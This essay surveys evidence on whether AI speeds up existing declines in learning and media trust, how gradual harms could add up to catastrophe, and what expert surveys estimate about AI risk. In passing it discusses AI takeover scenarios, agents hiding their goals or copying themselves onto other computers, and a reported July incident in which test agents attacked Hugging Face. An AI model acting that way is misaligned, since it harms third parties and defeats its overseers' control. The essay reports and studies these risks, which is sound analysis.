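Taken at face value, the OECD reading scores are inconsistent with a mere continuation of the earlier decline, while those of American eighth-graders fit one almost perfectly. However, the American test took place early in 2024, when pupils had had access to chatbots for little more than a year. In science, where the OECD average fell until 2022 and then levelled off, c is positive. Pupils can use chatbots for science homework too, so anyone who blames AI for the faster fall in reading has to explain why science scores levelled off.

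The estimates are also fragile. If the 2022 reading average had been 3 points lower, c would shrink from −3.1 to −1.7. For trust in the media, even the sign of c depends on the starting year, so someone could choose a year that supports their opinion about AI. Gallup's *Media Confidence in U.S. Matches 2016 Record Low* gives 32% for 2016 and 34% for 2022. A line that starts in 2016 rises slightly until ChatGPT appears and then falls, so c is about −2.3. A line that starts in 2020, when trust was 40%, falls by 3 points a year before ChatGPT and by 2 points a year afterwards, so c is +1 and the decline appears to have slowed.

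### The pandemic, smartphones and the date when AI arrived

Schools closed in 2020, between two rounds of PISA. The pandemic probably lowered the 2022 scores, which makes the earlier trend look steeper. If pupils had recovered, scores would have risen by 2025, so the further fall suggests that something else was lowering them. But the pupils tested in 2025 were about ten when schools closed, while those tested in 2022 were about thirteen. Missing school at ten may do more lasting damage to reading, in which case part of the acceleration is a delayed effect of the pandemic. The formula gives the same c whether the acceleration comes from this delayed effect or from something else.

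Smartphones pose a different problem, because their influence probably didn't grow in a straight line. A pupil who took the test in 2015 was already about ten or twelve when smartphones became common, while one who took it in 2025 had grown up with them. Each new group of pupils has had more years of exposure, starting younger. If phones harm reading, the losses could get bigger from one round to the next even if AI had no effect. A model that allows only a straight line before 2022 would count this curve as part of c.

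The date of AI's arrival is open to dispute, because "before AI" often means only "before chatbots". *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) appeared shortly before ChatGPT and blames AI for much of the damage already done to public debate. Search engines and social media feeds use machine learning to choose what each person sees, and companies tune them to maximise revenue. The paper argues that this has encouraged polarisation and helped people who spread disinformation. If so, part of the decline that supposedly preceded AI was caused by an earlier kind of AI, and t₀ should be at least ten years earlier. The claim is hard to prove, partly because American trust in the media had fallen by at least 15 points before social media existed.

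Better evidence would come from comparing countries or schools that had similar trends before AI but now use it in different amounts. The 2025 round of PISA asked pupils about chatbots, so researchers could check whether reading fell further below its earlier trend in countries where more pupils used them. But those countries may also have the most phones, which could explain the difference. The Indian Express reports a comparison between pupils, in which those who used AI to learn and had been taught to judge its answers tended to do better than frequent users who had not been taught this. This fits the experiments in which whether a tool helped depended on its design, but the pupils may have done better because better schools teach this skill more often.

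### Why an old decline can still be a new problem

AI could be harmful even if c were exactly zero. Suppose that phones had been lowering scores by 2 points a year, and that this effect stopped in 2022 because nearly every child already had one. If AI then began to lower scores by 2 points a year, scores would keep falling at the same rate, although AI now caused the whole decline. A remedy aimed at phones would no longer work.

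In *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, Hendrix interviews researchers who propose one such cause. Universities, courts and the press depend on expertise, established ways of making decisions and contact between people. The researchers argue that AI erodes all three while working as intended. This mechanism differs from polarisation or lost advertising revenue, even if it also shows up in surveys as falling trust.

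A change in scale can also stop a remedy from working. An office that can answer 1,200 letters a month can handle 1,000. If AI makes letters so easy to write that the office receives 3,000 a month, it leaves 1,800 of them unanswered, although no single letter is worse than before. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) describes this danger for public institutions in general, which rely on the effort of taking part to keep the number of submissions manageable.

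The same reasoning limits what Kapoor and Narayanan's cost estimates can show. According to PolitiFact, the man who cloned Joe Biden's voice for a robocall in January 2024 said the audio took him 20 minutes and cost $1. An impersonator might have charged $300, which a well-funded campaign could easily have paid for one such call. But a thousand fakes, each aimed at a different local election, would cost $300,000 with impersonators and $1,000 with AI. Somebody would still have to get people to listen to them, so the shortage of attention remains the better reason not to be alarmed.

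The reason there were so few deceptive fakes is also disputed. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a different paper from the study of the Russian-linked news site with the same title, rejects explanations based on cost, quality and distribution. It finds that influencers and political consultants often make their use of AI obvious to avoid legal trouble and reputational damage. The consultant behind the Biden robocall faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. If fear of such penalties keeps deception rare, the low numbers result partly from people taking the problem seriously, and would be a bad reason to stop doing so.

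A harm can be both familiar and severe. A town that floods every few years has good reason to object to a new development upstream that would raise the water by half a metre, and it may have more reason than a dry town because its defences are already at their limit. Similarly, losing another half year does serious harm to a pupil who was already a year and a half behind. In the legal review journal Jotwell, a reviewer who admires the normal-technology essay argues that its case against drastic intervention doesn't extend to laws on existing harms, such as deepfakes and misinformation.

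AI did not start these declines, so a remedy that deals only with AI will probably disappoint. AI may still deserve special attention, depending on how much harm it adds and how easily people can prevent it. The grave form of the view is better reasoned than the other, but it needs evidence that the declines are speeding up, which the long-run data can't yet provide.

### The takeover and economic scenarios

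Even if the continuation view is right about schools and the news, it has no bearing on whether an AI system could take control. It extrapolates from trends that researchers have measured for decades, and there is no such trend for AI agents that hide their goals or copy themselves onto other computers. Whether that could happen depends on how training shapes the agents and how well people supervise them, not on how long reading scores have been falling.

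In the economic scenarios, the danger comes partly from AI strengthening old tendencies in business and politics. Christiano expects AI to widen an existing gap between what people can and can't measure, and Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from automation to lobby as tobacco companies did. A critic who shows that AI merely strengthens such tendencies therefore agrees with much of the argument. To refute it, the critic would have to show that the tendencies stop short of disaster, for example because voters and regulators can still push back.

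Kapoor and Narayanan do reject the takeover scenario, but for other reasons. They call catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. They argue that organisations give a system important work only after it has proved reliable at less important work, so a system that carried out its instructions in absurd or dangerous ways would fail early and be redesigned. Their guide says that a reader can consistently accept their views on the economy and reject their views on safety. The journalist Derek Thompson does roughly that. According to their May 2026 reply to him, he agrees that AI will change the labour market slowly but thinks its dangers in hacking and biology justify extraordinary government action.

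The July attack on Hugging Face complicates the argument about early failure, because the agents harmed another company during a test, before anyone had trusted them with important work. OpenAI shut the tests down afterwards, as Kapoor and Narayanan would expect. Their argument therefore holds only if early failures remain small enough for people to stop and learn from them.

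## How gradual harms differ from catastrophe, and how they could lead to one

People can learn from a failure only if they survive it, notice it and still have the means to respond. Gradual harms and catastrophes differ in how well they meet these conditions. The table compares six of these harms by how severe they are, how fast they arrive, whether people can undo them, whether people keep the means to correct course (such as elections, courts and schools), and whether people have earlier experience to learn from. The entries are rough judgements about each harm on its own.

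| Harm | Severity | Speed | Can people undo it? | Do they keep the means to correct course? | Is there experience to learn from? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eroded learning | Weaker skills for many people, hardly any direct deaths | Years | Mostly, if pupils get the practice they missed | Yes, schools can change exams and homework | Plenty, including trials and decades of test scores |
| Unreliable recordings | Wrong verdicts and unpunished abuses | Hours for one fake, years for lost trust | Often, but not for every victim | Partly, since courts and newspapers depend on evidence | A good deal, from forged letters and photographs |
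| Propaganda | From a lost election to support for a war | Days to years | Often, for example at a later election | Partly, since it works on the voters who would do the correcting | A long history, but only a few years of it with AI chatbots |
| Engineered pandemic | Millions of deaths or more | Weeks to months | Not the deaths, but societies can rebuild | Yes, under great strain | Natural pandemics |
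| Economy that pursues the wrong goals | From worse products to mass death | Years to decades | Early on, perhaps not later | Less and less, as people come to depend on the systems | Some, from tobacco, pollution and the 2010 flash crash |
| AI takeover | Up to extinction | Disputed, from days to years | Probably not | No | Very little beyond small incidents such as the July attack |

No single measure separates gradual harms from catastrophe. A pandemic could kill far more people than propaganda, but it would leave governments and laboratories that could prepare for the next one. Propaganda, which kills few people directly, can damage a society's ability to correct its mistakes.

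Speed is an especially poor guide to severity. Gradual disempowerment would be as slow as the erosion of learning, yet it could be permanent, because people would eventually have no effective way to strike, vote or refuse orders. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, philosophers who study how humanity might survive AI, also treat speed and severity as independent. A sudden nuclear war might leave survivors at subsistence level, while AI systems might gather power slowly before destroying humanity.

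Whether people can undo a harm depends partly on whether they still have the means to correct it. A school can help pupils who never learned to write unaided as long as it has teachers who did. A reversible harm can therefore become permanent if people neglect it for long enough. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that slow harms attract less attention than catastrophes because there may be no single event that clearly breaks a rule.

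### The accumulative hypothesis

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that harms that each look survivable could together cause an existential catastrophe. Under her accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society's ability to absorb shocks and recover, until some event causes an irreversible collapse. Under the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe comes from one abrupt event, usually a superintelligent system taking control. Toby Ord, a prominent writer on existential risk, defines an existential catastrophe as a single turning point, which excludes a series of setbacks that add up to the same outcome.

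In the decisive case, a single source of disruption quickly reaches every important part of society. In the accumulative case, several AI systems each disrupt a few parts, such as banks or elections. These disruptions spread through the connections between those parts and make one another worse. Each disruption also leaves society less able to deal with the next.

Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, uses financial crises as the model for this kind of risk. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so the system still withstood shocks and no failure prompted stricter rules. Eventually, reserves were so low that a shock the banks could once have absorbed could cause a crisis. A lack of accidents is therefore weak evidence that a society is still resilient.

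Making other systems more efficient can also use up their reserves. In *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, an expert on food and water security warns that farming becomes less resilient if it relies too much on any one technique. A farmer who follows an AI system's advice to plant only the most profitable crop may earn more every year until a disease attacks that crop.

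### The perfect storm

Kasirzadeh illustrates her hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040, which she calls "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and lost trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

By then, deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals have turned household devices into botnets that can attack power grids, and small private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Democracies have adopted surveillance methods once associated with dictatorships, and people censor themselves because they assume that someone is watching. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. AI systems also discriminate in whom they single out for scrutiny, and often nobody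 is accountable.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down financial markets that AI had already made unstable, and the crash leads to riots. Years of disinformation have left people so divided that attempts to restore order fail. Small faults in AI systems become serious and disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

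The story shows clearly how one harm can worsen another, but not how much the earlier erosion contributed to the collapse. Kasirzadeh writes that a modest disturbance could bring down a sufficiently fragile society, but the trigger in the story is a large one, simultaneous blackouts on three continents. If they lasted for weeks, they might kill a million people even in a healthy society. The story also doesn't show why recovery would be impossible. Wars and broken infrastructure would make it slow. The engineered pathogens might prevent it, but they play no part in the collapse.

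### The polycrisis

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes a path to existential catastrophe that doesn't need a single trigger. The argument is that AI will cause several distinct harms, that these will interact to do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone, and that the total will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe. Bales starts from a world in which no single actor dominates, people can keep up with the pace of change, and no AI agent pursues a goal without limit.

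Some of the interactions he proposes link two particular harms. A cyberattack could spread the knowledge needed to build a weapon, and people alienated by inequality may be more easily taken in by disinformation. But Bales relies mainly on harms that reduce society's capacity to respond to problems in general, and he describes four ways this could happen:

- Unemployment and inequality undermine the social contract. Ambitious people who can't get into the elite draw on popular anger to attack it, and the conflict weakens the state.
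- One AI harm after another exhausts institutions, much as Covid left British hospitals with little spare capacity at its peaks.
- Rich people protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, so those with the most influence have less reason to fix the problems.
- Disinformation and rapid change make it harder for people to agree on what is wrong and what to do about it.

The Covid example shows that capacity can run out during an emergency, but not that it stays exhausted afterwards. The argument depends on lasting damage, and inequality and distrust are better candidates for that because they can persist for decades.

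Bales sees three routes from a weakened society to an existential catastrophe. A few governments, companies or countries could gain so much power that nobody can check them. People could hand most decisions to competing AI systems that serve narrow interests or pursue bad proxies for what people want, as in the scenarios of Christiano and of Kulveit and colleagues. Or AI systems could take over more easily, because they would already hold much of the power and society would struggle to agree on the danger. Someone who thinks today's institutions would stop a takeover therefore has reason to care whether those institutions last.

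The first route seems to conflict with the rest of the argument, since it starts with weak states and the argument ends with all-powerful ones. Bales replies that some states could grow stronger while others weaken, or that a weak state could fall to a coup and then become strong under its new rulers. Both are possible, but each makes the argument depend on a further condition.

### What a loss of resilience could do to the odds

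An invented example, which comes from neither paper, shows how much resilience could matter. Let p be the chance that a shock from which society can't recover strikes in a given year. The chance of at least one such shock in 50 years is

1 − (1 − p)^50

With p at 0.1%, this is about 5%. If weaker institutions raise p to 1%, it is about 39%.

| State of the institutions | Yearly chance (p) | Chance over 50 years |
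|---|---|---|
| Strong throughout | 0.1% | 5% |
| Weak for ten years, then repaired | 1% for 10 years, 0.1% for 40 | 13% |
| Slowly weakening | Rises steadily from 0.1% to 1% | 24% |
| Weak throughout | 1% | 39% |

The risk can rise even if shocks don't become more common. If a severe shock strikes on average once every 20 years and society would fail to recover from 2% of them, p, the annual chance of such a failure, is 0.1%. If society would fail to recover from 20% of them, p is 1%. The large increase thus depends on the assumption that weaker institutions make failure ten times as likely. If they only doubled p to 0.2%, the chance of failure over 50 years would be about 10%.

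All these inputs are made up. To replace them with estimates, researchers would need to know how often severe shocks occur, how often a society would fail to recover from one, and how much AI changes that. Long records of wars, famines and pandemics provide some evidence about the first. The second is much harder to estimate because humanity has never suffered an unrecoverable collapse. Researchers could compare how countries with stronger and weaker institutions came through the same shock, but a failing country can get outside help that wouldn't exist in a global collapse.

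Vredenburgh suggests learning from the stress tests that central banks have relied on since the financial crisis, which calculate whether a bank could still meet its obligations after a sudden shock. An equivalent for AI might simulate a long power cut during which fake emergency messages circulate, and measure how quickly hospitals and officials restore services. Kasirzadeh wants computer simulations of how the harms interact. As early as 2022, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* called for estimates of the likelihood of the different links between present harms and existential risk.

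### Recovery and offsetting effects

Many past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity or its ability to rebuild. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more connected, so a failure in one region can spread everywhere, as Covid did. But connections also help people recover. Scientists shared the virus's genetic sequence within weeks, and companies in several countries had vaccines within a year. Greater connection means that a collapse could spread further than in the past, but not that it would be permanent.

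Harms can also offset one another. Bales acknowledges that a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation that reduces other harms, and that AI might make governments more capable. He sets such effects aside because he wants to find out how things could go badly wrong, as NASA does when it studies how a space mission might fail. This is a sensible way to look for dangers, but estimating how likely they are would require taking the helpful effects into account.

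Jedlička similarly objects that Kasirzadeh leaves out resistance and correction. This is slightly unfair, since her diagram of the accumulative path includes temporary recoveries, but she does assume that society becomes more fragile overall, which is the point in dispute. Vredenburgh's account of the banks gives one reason to think Kasirzadeh may be right. People usually tighten rules after a visible failure, and a system that is slowly losing its reserves may not fail visibly until it is too late.

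### Whether any problem could count as existential

If every harm that weakens society a little, such as poor diets, traffic jams or loneliness, counts as an existential risk, the term no longer helps people decide what to work on first. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) proposes using it primarily for extinction. That would make the term clearer, but it would leave out a permanent dictatorship, which most people would consider nearly as bad. Cappelen and colleagues think people should choose a definition based on how useful it is.

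Kasirzadeh's hypothesis about existential risk covers only "critically significant" social harms, but she leaves open how to set the threshold. One reasonable rule would be to count a harm only if it seriously weakens something a society needs in order to recover, as propaganda or fake recordings might weaken elections and courts. Eroded learning would meet this rule less directly, because it would have to continue until a society had too few competent engineers, doctors and officials to rebuild.

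Even a good threshold can fail if people apply it to one decision at a time. Vredenburgh makes this point about the precautionary principle, the rule that governments should avoid policies with a suitable likelihood of very serious harm. Suppose a regulator rejects any AI system that would raise the yearly chance of collapse by 0.1 percentage points or more. Ninety systems that each raise it by 0.01 points would all pass, but together they would raise the yearly chance from 0.1% to 1%. Somebody therefore has to monitor the combined risk. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings, as financial regulators do, alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI.

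### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms

If present harms can add up to a catastrophe, reducing them also reduces existential risk. But many critics think talk of catastrophe distracts from those harms. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru has called such talk a diversion by people who also invest heavily in AI companies. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords also warned against letting exaggerated fears distract policymakers, although its committee did not rule out catastrophe.

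Swoboda and colleagues set out the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms by increasing investment in AI, letting technology executives dominate the policy debate, and directing companies and politicians towards future systems. They find little evidence for the causal claims. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion after 2022, but the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the worry about existential risk. More investment could also pay for work on both kinds of harm. One of the authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but readers can check the reasoning for themselves.

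Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) side with the critics. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, and hardly any discussion of infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. They think this speculation hinders the regulation of present harms. Their examples, such as a failed Californian bill on catastrophic risks, show that fear of catastrophe has influenced politics, but not that legislators would otherwise have done more about present harms.

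The most direct evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read five news items about existential risks, others read about immediate risks or benefits, and a control group read none. Reading about existential risks led participants to rate AI as more capable of causing them, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants considered more likely than existential risks throughout.

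One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The larger third experiment found no such effect. The experiments are therefore evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make ordinary people stop caring about bias or job losses.

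They are less informative about governments and funders. A participant can rate two risks highly, but a parliamentary committee has limited time and a research funder has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the effect on agendas, funding and regulators remains an open question. Researchers could check whether hearings and grants on present harms fell where politicians took up existential risk, compared with similar places where they did not.

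Campaigners who worry about catastrophe may do better by talking about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern about AI rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health, while warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. Experts worry about both kinds of harm. When *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked experts for their top three concerns over five years, 27% included weapons and cyberattacks, 24% concentrated power, and 22% disinformation.

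Some research helps with both gradual harms and catastrophic risk. Kasirzadeh cites methods for understanding how a model reaches its outputs, which researchers developed to address social harms and now extend to existential ones. Other work competes for the same money, since a grant for detecting deepfakes can't also fund tests of whether agents have hidden goals.

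## How likely experts think the outcomes are

Published estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe range from well below 1% to 70%. They are hard to compare because the people who gave them often answered different questions. Carlsmith reached an estimate of 5% by multiplying the probabilities he gave to six premises, whereas most of the figures below come from asking a group of people for a probability directly.

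### A ranking of 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* compares 24 kinds of risk. For the paper, researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland questioned 272 experts in late 2025. The experts came from 37 countries, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds (three in this study), read one another's reasons and can revise their answers. This makes it harder for a famous participant to sway the others and removes some disagreements caused by misread definitions.

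The experts considered the five years to late 2030 and rated only risks in their own field. For each risk, they divided a 100% probability among five levels of harm. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a comparable harm such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. For 18 of the 24 risks, their average estimate of the chance of reaching this level was at least 10% if governments and organisations took no new measures. With pragmatic, cost-effective measures, the average estimate stayed above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

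| Risk, by average severity | Severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe without new measures (95% interval) | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
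| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The other two risks above 10% with pragmatic measures were environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception and weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or an accident. "False information" means errors that AI spreads inadvertently, since deliberate disinformation has its own category.

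False information ranks fifth because experts expect it to cause a lot of damage short of catastrophe. They gave misalignment about a 17% chance of catastrophe, higher than for false information, but a lower average severity. The first four risks are too close together for their order to mean much.

The intervals show how much the panel's average might change with different experts, not how far it might be from the truth. The researchers described the pragmatic measures in one sentence, and each expert may have imagined different ones, so the fall from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities doesn't measure the effect of any particular policy.

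### What the $100 billion threshold lets in

In the Delphi study, a cyberattack that killed nobody would count as catastrophic if it did as much damage as Hurricane Katrina, which cost about $125 billion in 2005 and killed fewer than 2,000 people. US agencies value each life saved at more than $10 million when they weigh safety rules against their costs. By that standard, a million deaths are a loss of over $10 trillion, a hundred times the study's financial threshold.

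Experts may also have differed over which losses to count. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that cybercrime losses recorded by the FBI reached nearly $21 billion in 2025. At that rate, losses would total more than $100 billion over five years, so an expert who counted ordinary fraud would reach the threshold without expecting a large disaster.

According to the study, experts may have focused on financial harm because it is easy to quantify, and the thresholds used for different harms may not be equally severe. We can't tell how much of the 21.5% refers to mass death.

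Adding up the probabilities of the separate risks would also be a mistake, since eighteen risks at 10% each would give an impossible 180%. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% (1 − 0.9^18) if the risks were independent, but only 10% if the same disaster lay behind all 18. The categories overlap a great deal. For example, an AI-designed virus would belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and competition between developers might help cause it. The experts never estimated the chance of at least one catastrophe, so the study has no overall figure.

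### The survey of AI researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its fourth survey in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024, before the July attack on Hugging Face. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

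The main question, about extinction or permanent disempowerment, had no deadline. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. A quarter of the answers were 1% or lower, according to the figures quoted by Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

The median had doubled since 2023, from 5% to 10%, but the mean had risen only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few of them change their minds. The wording of the question matters about as much. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that between 38% and 51% of researchers in the 2023 round gave at least 10%, depending on the phrasing.

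Wording affected the answers about timing even more. The researchers' answers implied a 50% chance by 2042 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but didn't reach a 50% chance that every occupation could be automated until 2098. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the 56-year gap suggests that many respondents hadn't thought through what their answers implied.

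People who worry about AI may be more likely to reply to such a survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the invitations don't mention risk and that respondents are paid. In 2023, respondents who had thought little about the effects of very advanced AI gave the same median as everyone else, 5%. This is good evidence that committed campaigners didn't produce the result, although the 90% who didn't reply in 2024 could differ in other ways. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less.

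The same researchers worried more about gradual harms than about a takeover. When asked about the next thirty years, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned that AI would help spread false information, such as deepfakes, and 46% were as concerned about a powerful AI with badly set goals. In a different survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Someone can consistently give extinction a 10% chance and worry more about a smaller harm that seems almost certain.

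### Superforecasters and AI experts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters estimated the chances of various disasters by 2100 and tried to change one another's minds. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events such as elections and wars.

The median AI expert put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12% and about 2%. The gap barely narrowed after months of argument. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI.

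The institute later checked some of the shorter-term forecasts. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by then, and the experts 8.6%. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, which is a reason to be wary of their low estimates of the danger. But forecasters can misjudge how fast AI improves and still be right about whether it will kill people.

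The institute now runs a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026, it asked them about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive (about 800 million today) within five years. In its "slow" scenario for AI progress up to 2030, AI is only a capable assistant, while in the "rapid" one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities:

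| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Combining the rows into one forecast would require the probability of each scenario, which the panel's answers do not quite give. *Introducing LEAP* includes a correction to an earlier result, which showed only that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fitted best. This is not the same as a 23% probability for that scenario, because an expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose it gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that everybody will and a 77% chance that nobody will.

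The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster 70%. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happened, had a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031. For the experts, that implies a chance of roughly 15% by then.

The Delphi panel estimated a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone by late 2030, although its threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher. Its definition of catastrophe also included harms not measured in money or deaths, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the panel, whose members specialise in AI risk, seems to have been more pessimistic.

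### The same question, different people

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much estimates depend on who is asked. Its question about extinction or disempowerment was adapted from the AI Impacts survey, but the respondents were attendees at a Harvard event on the subject. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times that of the AI researchers in 2023. The Harvard respondents were also asked to assume that AI development continued unimpeded, which probably raised their answers somewhat.

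Selection bias can also lower survey estimates of the risk. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about their field.

The estimates that reached the news in September came from individuals, and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists three. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% but gave no date, so he may not disagree with Hubinger about the next ten years. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, so someone who expects governments to act could accept his figure and still think extinction unlikely.

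Such details easily get lost. A summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) puts the risk at more than 10% "this decade", but the article quotes Hubinger as saying "within the next decade", a period more than twice as long.

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, the estimates from 241 language models agree with the AI researchers' median. This adds little independent evidence, because the models learn from text that includes news about surveys of AI researchers.

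### What the figures can support

Nobody can check forecasts of extinction the way weather forecasters check theirs, by seeing whether it rained on about 30% of the days they gave a 30% chance of rain. The lack of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence about the risk. Even if the chance of one had been 10% a year since ChatGPT appeared, there would have been a 66% chance of getting through four years without one. The AIxrisks review counts the ways a disaster could happen, but that count doesn't show how likely a disaster is.

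The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called a 10% chance of extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" in an interview quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. But he also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it". If he is right, the 10% figure means little more than that extinction is unlikely but the risk is not negligible.

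AI Impacts regards the answers to its own survey as rough guesses, but thinks they disprove the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried. Readers can also use the surveys to compare answers from the same people. The experts gave higher figures for rapid progress, which shows that they think speed adds to the danger, even if all their numbers are too high or too low.

Hanania argues that outsiders can usually trust a consensus of experts, but that this field has none. For some decisions, the lack of consensus doesn't matter. Suppose a safety rule would halve the risk of an AI catastrophe, and its drawbacks would be as bad as a 0.1% chance of that catastrophe. The rule is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.2%, so someone who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38% and someone who believes 18% should both support it. If the drawbacks were ten times as bad, the risk would have to be above 2%, and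 only the second person should support the rule.

People who agree about the risk may also disagree about what to do. When AI Impacts asked researchers which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

A low risk estimate is a poor argument against regulation if the forecaster expects regulation to keep the risk low. In the 2026 panel, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Asking the panel to estimate the risk with and without such restrictions would show how much its low estimates depend on expecting them.
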